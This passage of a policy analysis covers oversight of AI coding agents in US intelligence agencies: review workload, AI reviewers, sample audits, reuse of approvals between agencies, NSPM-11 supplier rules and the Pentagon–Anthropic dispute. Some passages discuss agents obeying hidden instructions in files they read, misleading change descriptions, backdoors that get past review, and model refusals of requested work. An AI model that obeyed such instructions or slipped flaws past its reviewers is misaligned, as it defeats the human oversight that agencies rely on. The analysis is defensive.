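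### A company that doubled its output

The other two premises have better evidence. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing rose to only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

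The company coped partly by doing more human review, but mostly by moving review to automated tools. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reviewers also commented less often, on about 39% of pull requests at first and 21% by the end, and approved about half without comment throughout. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to a merge.

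An agency might see a smaller increase in code. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools and had many new code repositories, so He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound. Their main estimate, which removes trends that affected all developers in a given month, is that AI raised a developer's output by 46%. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older ones, the estimated rise was only 12%, which could be due to chance. An agency that mostly maintains old software may therefore have more time before its reviewers fall behind.

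The company's software did not visibly get worse. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden rise in faulty changes that people noticed and undid.

Revert rates show much less about other kinds of quality. A developer may repair a bad change with a new one instead of reverting it. The number of reverts can also grow while the rate stays flat or falls. At this company, reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, but total pull requests rose faster. Developers also won't revert a change because of a flaw they haven't found. The revert rate would not reflect a backdoor that let a program work normally, or an import program that dropped one port's records for six months before an analyst noticed.

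He and colleagues also found that developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository in the week after merging an AI-written change than after merging other changes. But the developers were also more likely to open a new feature, by almost the same margin, which suggests they were busier rather than writing worse code. The researchers could not see which files each fix changed, so they call this result only suggestive.

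### When the hours run out

At some point, a team makes too many changes for people to review them all. Suppose a team's 20 developers each make 10 changes a week, and a colleague needs 30 minutes to review each change.

| Output | Changes per week | Review hours per week | Hours per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 200 | 100 | 5 |
| 2.09 times | 418 | 209 | about 10.5 |
| 10 times | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50 |

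Before the team uses agents, review takes up 12.5% of a 40-hour week, within the 10% to 15% that *The End of Code Review* (2026) gives for large organisations. At 2.09 times the output, review takes about a quarter of the week. That is heavy but possible, especially if agents save developers time on writing code. At ten times the output, the team would need 25 full-time reviewers, which is more people than it has.

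If the developers spent half their week on review, they could check 800 changes, four times the original number. Above that number, the team would be at agent scale. The ten-fold case is hypothetical. The company that He and colleagues studied was far below it and introduced its in-house agents only near the end of the study.

Thirty minutes may also be too little. The company's median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. If review time grew in proportion, the 209 hours would become about 364, or 18 hours a week for each developer. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments about AI-generated code than about human-written code. However, He and colleagues found no such increase.

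An intelligence agency would struggle to hire 25 more reviewers, because each would need a clearance, approval for any compartment the code belongs to, and enough knowledge of the program to recognise a mistake. A commercial company can move reviewers from a quiet team to a busy one, but an agency can't do this if only two developers have access to a compartment. When one of them is on leave, the other must either merge changes that no one else has read or wait for their colleague to return.

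### What human reviewers catch

Human review helps only if people read the code carefully, and they don't always. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. Some engineers left no comment even on code with bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment.

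Labelling code as written with AI had no detectable effect on the engineers' ratings or on how many comments they made, so an agency shouldn't assume that such a label will make reviewers look harder. The engineers did rate identical code as more secure when its author appeared to be senior. Reviewers might also rate an agent's code as more secure if it is submitted under a senior developer's name, though Butler and colleagues did not test code that an agent had submitted by itself.

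*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and most said they trusted AI-written pull requests less at first than human-written ones. But they described much the same range of checks for both, so their distrust may not lead them to find more flaws.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests by agents in public projects. But people did not seem to neglect agents' code more than other people's. In projects where both agents and people submitted pull requests, 29% of agents' and 35% of people's had no review, and a person took part in reviewing about 30% of each. The content of the reviews differed more clearly, with instructions to an AI tool making up about a quarter of human comments on agents' code and under 2% of those on people's code.

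Reviewers may also have more to judge than before. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 56% of developers agreed that authors now discuss a change's design less before submitting it, and 15% disagreed. A reviewer who first sees the design in a finished pull request has to judge it along with the code.

None of these studies measured what share of the flaws in agent-written code human reviewers catch. An agency that relies on human review would have to measure this with its own staff.

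### AI as the reviewer

*The End of Code Review* goes further than Weatherford, claiming that human review is now redundant because agents can find defects, enforce style and spread knowledge of the code at lower cost. It also claims that a system in which agents write code and people must review it is unstable. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment or didn't review them at all, which fits the second claim. But tests of AI reviewers don't support the claim that human review is redundant.

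*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes from public projects, each containing a bug that people had since confirmed and fixed. The best reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time. Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time. An Opus 5 review cost about $3 and took about 10 minutes.

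Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would have caught 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 50% for people alone. The researchers chose about half of the bugs from those that human reviewers had caught before the merge and half from those that people found only afterwards, so the 50% does not measure human skill. The results for each half are more useful. Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the bugs that reviewers had missed, which is a strong reason to add AI review, but it missed 20.4% of those they had caught, which is a reason to keep human reviewers as well.

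AI reviewers would probably do worse on an agency's code than on public projects. Their performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two private repositories at a large company. Only 22.8% of the bugs in those changes were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. Finding the rest required wider knowledge of the project or testing the running program.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports a similar result from a much smaller test. AI reviewers caught anywhere from none to all of the planted bugs in short functions, depending on how much specialist knowledge each bug required. For one function, all five reviews raised a different concern and declared the code correct. The test is weak evidence because it used so few functions, but the problem could be serious for software that handles data from a secret collection system, because no public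 text explains that system's rules.

A model reviewing its own code can miss vulnerabilities. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models missed 19 of 89 proven vulnerabilities in code they had written. A model from another company might catch some of these, but an isolated network may have only one family of models. Yang and colleagues also saw AI reviewers accept misleading descriptions of a change. An agent that misunderstood its task could write such a description by accident, and an attacker could write one deliberately.

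An AI reviewer can also identify a defect and still accept the patch. In tests for *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, accepted 28 wrong patches at one setting, though it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have decided that the ticket didn't require the missing behaviour. A pipeline that acted only on "pass" or "fail" would ignore these warnings.

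People can't read every comment that AI reviewers write, and many of the comments are not useful. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* reports that developers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions. A draft review from an AI may not help a human reviewer find the worst problems. In an experiment with 29 developers, reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), reviewers who started from an AI draft found significantly more low-severity problems but not more high-severity ones. The experiment used a much older model, and a current one might do better.

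### Five ways to reduce the load

An agency could require human approval only for critical code, as the Pentagon does. If a tenth of the 2,000 weekly changes in the illustration affected critical code, people would have 200 to read, the same number as before agents. But a harmful change to code that nobody had marked as critical, such as a faulty date repair in a program that other software relies on, would go in without human approval. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes a tool that can help reviewers by pointing them to particular parts of a file. But people should decide what counts as critical, with no input from the agent that wrote the change.

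Reviewing a random sample would show how good the unread changes are. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, calculate how large a sample has to be. If a share *f* of changes is bad and reviewers recognise every bad change they read, the chance of finding at least one in *n* reviews is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of changes are bad, reviewing 45 gives a 90% chance of finding at least one, and reviewing 90 gives a 99% chance. If reviewers recognise only half of the bad changes they read, they need to review 91 for a 90% chance. Sampling is therefore better at finding common problems than rare ones. A sample of 90 from 2,000 changes would miss a single backdoor 95.5% of the time.

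Bodkin and colleagues propose a more demanding kind of sampling for AI laboratories. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, ask the people responsible to explain it without AI, and pause its release if they couldn't. An agency could use this to check whether its developers still understand the code they approve. The auditors would still miss problems in work they didn't choose.

Automated checks such as tests, security scanners and AI reviewers can cover every change. They miss flaws that nobody designed a test for and flaws that depend on knowledge outside the code. An agent that writes both the code and its tests may make the same mistake in each. For example, if it reads the first number in a date as the month when it is the day, its test will expect the wrong date and the faulty code will pass.

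Smaller changes are easier to review. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the odds that an AI reviewer caught a bug fell by about 41% for each standard deviation increase in the logarithm of the number of changed lines. Earlier research they cite found that people also review large changes less effectively. An agency could set its pipeline to reject any agent's pull request longer than, say, 100 lines. But this wouldn't reduce the total amount of code, so it would save reviewers little time. A flaw that appears only when several small changes combine could also pass every review.

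Finally, an agency could cap agents' output by stopping them from opening pull requests when the queue would take more hours to review than the reviewers have. People could then review every change, so only the flaws they missed would get through. But useful work, including security fixes, would have to wait, so old flaws would stay in the software longer. Reviewers under pressure could also keep the queue short by approving changes without reading them. A cap makes the most sense for small compartmented projects, which can't borrow reviewers.

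An agency could combine several of these. In the ten-fold case, people could read the 200 critical changes and a random sample of 90 others, while automated checks run on everything. The reading would take 145 hours, or just over 7 hours a week for each developer. Weatherford is right that a team can't read everything at that volume, but it could still read many individual changes.

### Officials who keep the checks, and one who can't

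Kurt Jarvis of the Air Force Sustainment Center said at a software conference that he sees AI as little different from a new intern, according to GovCIO. He has kept his pipeline's quality checks and human approval. The comparison supports checking AI's work before using it, but an AI agent, unlike an intern, can produce ten times as much code as the people supervising it. Although Jarvis can run automated checks as often as he likes, his staff can meaningfully approve only as many changes as they have time to read.

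By contrast, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because cuts had left the department without enough staff or contract support (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wants AI tools to do the work and report back. He would let agents run without a person in the loop only if they had minimal privileges and the agency had analysed its networks, managed its risks well and kept a protected buffer zone between networks.

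At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, defended keeping people in the loop. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun, because the person who hands it over is still responsible for what happens.

Rojas was talking about AI in general, not code. His staffing problem is real and makes review difficult, but it doesn't make review unnecessary. His conditions would limit the damage an agent could do, but they would not show whether its code was correct. An agency in his position could cap how much code its agents produce or have its few reviewers check only the critical changes.

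Agencies that keep requiring human approval need to know whether reviewers are checking the code. According to GovCIO, Kevin Walsh of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, likes to measure how often developers reject AI-generated code, because accepting all of it would mean "some ugly code". A falling rejection rate could mean that the agents have improved or that the reviewers are tired. To find out which, an agency could plant known flaws in a few changes and count how many its reviewers catch, while blocking those changes from release.

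## Who should set and check the rules across agencies and suppliers?

An agency can plant flaws to test its own reviewers, but before it shares an agent or a program with another agency, it can't easily tell whether that agency does the same. The intelligence community could run one central platform for coding agents, agree on minimum standards that each agency meets on its own systems, or let each agency decide for itself.

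When President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February 2026, civilian agencies' responses offered a rough comparison of central and separate systems. The General Services Administration, which provides shared services to other agencies, announced that its central AI platform, USAi, would suspend every Anthropic model immediately. Among agencies with their own access, the personnel office blocked Claude at once, Veterans Affairs suspended it on 3 March, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of that week, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A central platform could withdraw a dangerous coding agent just as quickly. It could also spread a bad decision to every agency using it at once, and the court ruled in August that Trump's order was unlawful.

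No intelligence agency appears to have published results from any of the three arrangements, so the ratings below are judgements.

| | One central platform | Minimum standards, separate systems | Full agency discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow to build, quick to join | Moderate, because each agency must build and test its own system | Fast for agencies with skilled staff, slow for the rest |
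| Consistency | High | High for the basic controls | Low |
| Secrecy between agencies | Weakest, because one operator handles everyone's code | Strong, because each agency keeps its code and logs | Strongest |
| Damage from a single flaw | Could reach every agency, though one repair fixes it | Usually stays in one agency, unless the flaw is in a shared model or standard | Usually stays in one agency, but others may never hear of it |

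Secrecy is the hardest problem for a central platform. Its administrators would need to investigate faults in compartmented workspaces that most of them couldn't access. Repository names and session counts could also reveal to them that an agency had started a new project, even if they never opened a file.

Shared minimum standards, with each agency running its own systems, would suit most agencies better. For example, ODNI or CNSS could require every agent to have its own identity and let each agency choose how to provide it. A small IC element with few programmers might still do better using a larger agency's platform for work outside sensitive compartments.

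The White House has ordered a mix of the two. NSPM-11 gave ODNI, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the NSA director until 3 October to start joint exchanges, operating across several secure networks, for AI data and models. Agencies could take a model from an exchange and still set their own permissions for the agent that uses it.

### Reusing another agency's approval

ODNI is working on two projects that could support common standards. One is a policy framework for faster AI adoption, which it was developing in March. The other is a shared repository of cybersecurity authorizations, which would let an agency rely on another agency's tests of an application. According to ExecutiveGov, the repository is meant to save time and money. The ExecutiveGov article describing both projects also promotes a paid conference, and it doesn't discuss coding agents.

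Suppose DIA has approved a coding agent on its Top Secret network, and NGA wants to use the same one. NGA's authorizing official would find DIA's decision in the repository, with the test results and any conditions. She would compare the model, tool version, permissions and data DIA had approved with those NGA planned to use. She could reuse the results that didn't depend on those details and order new tests for the rest. She would still have to sign her own authorization, because ICD 503 requires approval in each environment.

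Some of DIA's work would transfer easily. A scan of the agent's software should give the same result at both agencies if they use the same version. Checks on the supplier should transfer too, and they can be slow. The Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance.

Tests of the agent's behaviour transfer less well between agencies. DIA might have tested it on one code repository and tickets that only DIA developers could write. If NGA let the agent read image files from foreign sources and send messages to another system, it would encounter hidden instructions that DIA never tested it against, and could do more harm by obeying them. DIA's approval, though correct for DIA, would give NGA almost no evidence about that risk.

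A product's name alone may not identify the model an agency is using. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Defence agencies used Claude Gov, a separate set of models with different safeguards and fewer limits on use. An official who saw only the name "Claude" in a repository could have relied on tests of the wrong model.

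DIA may also be unable to show NGA its evidence. If DIA tested the agent on compartmented code, the transcripts would carry the compartment's marking, and NGA's official would learn little more than that the agent passed. She should treat the pass as a reason to expect fewer problems, but she should still require a test.

Reuse also spreads mistakes. If DIA missed a flaw and five agencies relied on its test, all six would have the flaw. The repository should record which agencies have relied on each approval, so that DIA can warn them when it finds a flaw or withdraws its own authorization. Entries should also expire when the model changes.

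### ODNI and the White House

DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, has taken on the White House's AI portfolio and will lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. His attention matters because his office is responsible for much of the unfinished work on AI rules, including deciding which minimum practices still apply. Staff can draft the documents, but disputes between agencies often need a decision from the director.

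The director doesn't command the CIA or the Pentagon's agencies day to day, but the new role could help. A director who also speaks for the White House on AI may find it easier to get them to accept a common standard.

Independence is the larger concern. Clayton now has a White House role in an administration that wants fast adoption, while his office sets safeguards that may slow it. He may also need a company's cooperation on economic policy while ODNI is deciding whether that company's agent is safe. ExecutiveGov, citing Politico, reports that ODNI plans to take over In-Q-Tel from the CIA. This would add to the conflict, because ODNI would oversee an investor in some of the companies whose products it helps regulate.

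The president can fire any director at will, so ODNI was never a fully independent check. Clayton could reduce the conflict by leaving decisions about particular coding agents to the IC's chief AI officer and publishing an unclassified summary of every exception.

### Who can check when the logs are classified?

Journalists and researchers can't read an AI agent's logs on a Secret network, and NSPM-11 creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The memorandum also gives no specific role to inspectors general or Congress, so checks from outside an agency's management depend on older laws.

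**Inspectors general** have the best access. By law, the inspector general of the intelligence community can obtain records and question employees and contractors about programs the director of national intelligence is responsible for. Several agencies, including the CIA and the NSA, have their own inspectors general, who can examine an agency's systems more closely. An inspector with the right approvals could read the complete log of the repair to the shipping records and check whether the agent had opened a file it didn't need.

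The director can stop an inquiry by the IC's inspector general to protect vital national security interests, but must explain the reasons to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. A lack of staff is likely to limit oversight more often. An office that audits a few programs a year will see very few of the changes coding agents make, and its auditors may not be able to judge code.

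Civil liberties officers see a narrower set of problems. ODNI's civil liberties protection officer advises on privacy and reports directly to the director. Under ICD 505, this officer can see waivers of the minimum AI practices after agencies report them. That would help if an agency waived a test for a coding agent that handled Americans' data. But the officer would probably never hear about a coding agent that wrote an insecure login page, or an agency that broke a rule without asking for a waiver.

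The House and Senate intelligence committees can oversee the whole IC. The law requires the executive branch to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and they can hold closed hearings and influence budgets. But they mostly work from briefings and written reports that agencies prepare. Getting raw logs would usually take a specific request and perhaps a dispute over sources and methods.

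A formal notice to Congress can omit the information a committee most needs. When the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth sent the required letters to several congressional committees. The law allowed the designation only if less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the letters did not describe any such measures the department had considered.

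Public hearings are more useful for questions about policy. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on NSPM-11, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. A hearing could establish whether the governance policy exists, but not whether an agent misread a compartmented file.

ODNI could make all three kinds of oversight easier by setting one reporting standard. Each agency would report how many changes its AI coding agents made, what share of them people reviewed, and how many control incidents and waivers there were. The committees could compare those figures without seeing any code, and an inspector general could check them against a sample of the logs.

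### What NSPM-11 demands of suppliers

The White House told agencies to ensure that no company has the "capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that missions depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can do this through contracts "or other means".

A contract alone may not be enough, because the memorandum refers to what a supplier is able to do, and a contract only limits what it is allowed to do. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off despite any promise, but it can't switch off a copy that the agency keeps on its own network without supplier access. An air-gapped agent should therefore already meet most of this requirement, though the supplier could still refuse to provide the next version.

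The wording could also lead to disputes about refusals. A model trained not to write malicious software may refuse to help with a tool for an offensive cyber operation. The agency could then argue that the supplier has prevented its use, and the supplier that the model works as described. They can avoid this dispute by testing the agent on the intended work before signing and listing known refusals in the contract.

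NSPM-11 directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies, but it doesn't define a pattern. Officials can blame the supplier by ending a contract for default, or end it for convenience without assigning blame. The directive also covers subcontractors, so an agency might have to end a contract for a coding tool because of the company that supplied its model.

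An agency head may grant exceptions of up to a year, for example for testing, sharing threat intelligence or urgent operations. The head must personally report each exception to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days. The memorandum doesn't require a report to Congress.

The third demand gave agencies until 3 October to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly add the most advanced models from more than one company. Nguyen and Horowitz describe this as a hedge against vendor concentration, with termination as the backstop for the ban on "kill switches". The hedge will keep an agent working only if the agency has tested a second model and has the hardware to run it.

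### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute began before NSPM-11 and was about a similar issue, who controls a model after the government buys it. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

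The Pentagon argues that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, also warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reprints his 20 November remarks on CNBC, in which he said the company bars uses such as weapons development and battlefield management. Those limits are broader than the two restrictions that the district court said remained in the negotiations.

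Anthropic argues that its models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. It also says the government punished it for expressing these views. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on the first designation. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and that 10 U.S.C. 3252 did not support the government's action. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

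On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The two courts reached different results largely because they applied different laws. The appeals court held that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act does not require a hostile motive (Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026)), though the dissenting judge thought that it did.

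The evidence favours Anthropic on whether it can interfere with a model the government is already running. Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot access, change or shut down a deployed model, or see the Pentagon's prompts. The Pentagon has a better argument about future models. The appeals court relied on the fact that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But every company that trains a model has the same influence over its next version, which is a reason to test models from all of them.

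On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government opposed the request, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

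Until it decides, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for the department, but the ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government. This complicates sharing between agencies because if the CIA built a coding agent on Claude, NGA might be unable to use it, even with the CIA's complete test results.

### The NSA and Mythos

The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, has reportedly used one of Anthropic's most powerful models for much of the dispute. In April, Axios's *Scoop* cited two unnamed sources who said the agency was using Mythos Preview. They didn't know how the agency was using it, but other organisations with access mostly used it to search their own systems for vulnerabilities. In June, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* summarised a Financial Times report that the NSA was using Mythos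 for offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had placed about six engineers at the agency to adapt the model, and the NSA's use was exempt from the Pentagon's ban.

*Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press report, described the NSA in August as still testing Mythos on foreign networks. That is weak evidence about a secret American program, and no official appears to have confirmed the details of the NSA's use or announced its end.

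Michael says Mythos is a special case. In May, he called it "a separate national security moment" because it can find and repair vulnerabilities, and said the government as a whole was handling it. When asked in November whether the Pentagon was using Claude, he ruled out "war activities" and the uses that Anthropic refuses, but did not rule out other uses.

Lin saw the government's cooperation on Mythos as inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. More charitably, an agency could reasonably refuse to depend on a supplier for weapons and still use its model for a narrower job under close supervision. But code for offensive cyber operations is not low-risk, and the supplier's engineers are reportedly adapting the model. If the Pentagon believes close supervision makes this safe, it should explain why similar supervision could not make an ordinary coding agent safe.

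The arrangement may also need a formal exception under NSPM-11 if officials decide that Anthropic's conduct meets the test for termination. The exception would last at most a year, and the public might never learn of it.

### The cost of changing models

On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave Pentagon components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. A team with a coding agent built on Claude would have had until about 1 September to install and test another model. It is unclear whether the ban also affects code that Claude has already written, but a team with provenance records could at least find that code.

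Ordinary upgrades need testing too. Anthropic can't patch a Claude model like conventional software and has to train a new model to replace it. Lin's order describes how the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before use. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. For a coding agent, they would also need to test what it does with its permissions.

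The amount of testing grows quickly when an agency uses several suppliers. Suppose it uses three, each supplier releases four models a year, and fully testing each model takes one team four weeks. The agency would need 48 team-weeks a year to test all 12 models. If all 18 IC elements tested them separately, they would need 864. If one agency spent three weeks per model on common tests for everyone, and each element spent one week per model testing with its own data and permissions, the total would fall to 252. The common tests could run on the AI test range that officials must plan for national security work under NSPM-11.

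An agency could avoid this work by freezing the model, which would keep its tested behaviour broadly the same and prevent the supplier from changing it. But when researchers found a new kind of hidden instruction that fooled the model, the agency could not fix the model itself, although it could patch the surrounding software, narrow the agent's permissions or block the attack at the gateway. The model's training would also not cover flaws that researchers found later.

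NSPM-11 directs agencies to provide the most advanced models without delay and to approve any material modification, and these requirements can conflict. An agency could keep using the tested model while it tests the new one on the same past tasks, and set a date by which it must either switch or justify keeping the current model. For an urgent security fix, it could run a shorter set of tests and restrict the new model to proposing changes until the remaining tests are complete. It should also keep a second supplier's model tested and installed, so that a court ruling or a cancelled contract doesn't leave its developers without a working agent.

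## Must the controls come before the agents?

An agency that has chosen its rules and suppliers still has to decide whether to build the controls before it allows agents in large numbers or add them afterwards as it finds problems. In a May 2026 essay for Intelligence Community News, Weatherford argues that the IC needs to act "before the scale arrives, not after".

### The argument for acting early

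Weatherford starts from three premises:

1. Agents will work in the IC's development environments whether or not the agencies are ready for them.
2. More people are building software there, including analysts, and each new workspace is another place where a mistake or an attack can start.
3. Controls last longer and cover more when they are part of the workspace than when someone adds them afterwards.

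He concludes that agencies should build the controls now.

Agencies will probably use agents, because the president has ordered them to adopt AI quickly and several companies can supply models for classified networks. It is also plausible that the number of builders will grow. But the number of workspaces is a poor measure of risk, because a hundred workspaces that can each open one code repository may be safer than a single workspace that can open every repository.

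Weatherford's argument depends mostly on his claim that controls are harder to add later. He gives no example of an agency that tried, but there are good reasons to believe him. An agency that gave its agents separate identities after a year of use would have to find every agent running on a developer's account, replace its keys and repair every script that relied on the old access. Developers used to wide permissions would resist losing them. The agency also could not create logs for the months before logging began.

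Weatherford also warns that rivals are not waiting. He estimates that China spends about $2 billion a year on military AI and calls this comparable to US spending, yet he also cites a Pentagon request for $13.4 billion for AI in fiscal year 2026. The figures presumably count different things, and neither covers coding agents specifically. Competition with China is a reason to adopt agents quickly, but it doesn't show that controls should come first. Weatherford answers that good oversight gives officials the confidence to move beyond small trials.

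Coder sponsored the essay and sells the kind of infrastructure it recommends. The essay is also inconsistent about timing, because it discusses what will happen when agents arrive but ends by saying they "are already operating". If so, some agencies can no longer put controls in place first, and they would need to secure the agents they have before adding more.

The narrower argument, leaving aside the commercial interest, is that some controls take less work to build early and that an agency that didn't keep logs can't create them afterwards. This doesn't show that an agency needs to buy a new platform. Coder's claim about templates also weakens the case for urgency, because staff could add a missing rule later by editing the template. The urgent step would then be to manage workspaces centrally, by whatever means, and many of the detailed rules could come later.

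### The case for speed

In the speech in which he rejected waiting for a risk-free approach, Ratcliffe said the CIA used to buy technology so slowly that it was often out of date on arrival. Buying a new technology for the whole agency took as long as 24 months on average, he said, and a security assessment took at least nine more (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). An agency that had started such a process in January 2024 would have finished around October 2026, with a coding tool chosen when most such tools only suggested code.

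Delay also creates security risks. Old flaws stay in an agency's software longer if its developers lack tools that could help find and fix them, while attackers can use AI to look for the same flaws. An agency also learns which controls it needs partly by using agents. Ratcliffe wants the CIA to take "smart risks", experiment and correct its course as it goes.

The White House makes a similar complaint in NSPM-11, blaming earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. The memorandum doesn't identify which rules it means or estimate the delay they caused. It reflects a growing view in the White House that security agencies are adopting advanced AI too slowly while rivals such as China try to copy it, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

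Early rules can also be wrong. The Pentagon's cybersecurity guide for AI services, for example, may fit assistants but not agents. Staff have to follow a rule until someone changes it, even if it no longer reduces any risk. An agency that writes detailed rules for this year's agents could spend next year granting exceptions to them.

These are strong reasons not to demand complete safety before using an agent, but much weaker reasons to start without a log or a way to stop it. An agency can correct course only if it notices a mistake and can undo it. It can restore the previous version of a program, but it can't undo the disclosure of a source's name to an adversary. Ratcliffe himself said it would not be misplaced to compare the most advanced AI models to "digital nuclear weapons", a comparison that supports care as much as haste.

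Small Wars Journal notes that NSPM-11 drops its predecessor's layers of review before deployment and assumes that agencies can pursue speed and safety in parallel. That is possible for some controls, such as an AI reviewer, which staff can improve while agents are working. But staff have to decide whether an agent should have access to a compartment before it starts running.

### The Collingridge dilemma

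David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the underlying problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). One reason is entrenchment, as other systems, habits and interests come to depend on the technology.

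An agency could quickly come to depend on coding agents. Teams might promise software on schedules that only agents can meet, or move reviewers to other work. Developers might stop understanding programs that agents maintain. If the agency then discovered a serious fault, it could switch the agents off in minutes but might struggle to do without them.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable. He recommended decisions with a low "control cost", the cost of correcting a mistake. According to Genus and Stirling, he also favoured keeping several options open and choosing options with low fixed costs when the cost of a mistake was unknown. For an agency, this advice would count against a large, specialised control platform and against dependence on one supplier's agents.

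People may also know more at the start than Collingridge assumed. Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. He writes mainly about environmental, health and safety risks, and most of the successes he describes involved pollutants or materials that scientists already understood.

The same distinction is useful for coding agents. Security staff knew about stolen passwords, excessive permissions and malicious packages long before agents existed, so an agency has little reason to wait before controlling those risks. They know much less about how large numbers of agents might act together without being told to. Parson accepts that regulators may have to control a poorly understood risk more strictly than later proves necessary, provided they can tighten or loosen the rules as they learn. He also warns against treating diverse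 technologies as one thing because they share a name, and gives AI as an example. A rule for "agents that can merge code" would therefore be more useful than a rule for "AI".

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the case for intervention can weaken over time, because action based on better information may come too late to work. This argument is more convincing for harms that spread quickly or are irreversible than for errors such as a badly formatted date, which an agency can correct whenever someone finds it.

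### A simple cost model

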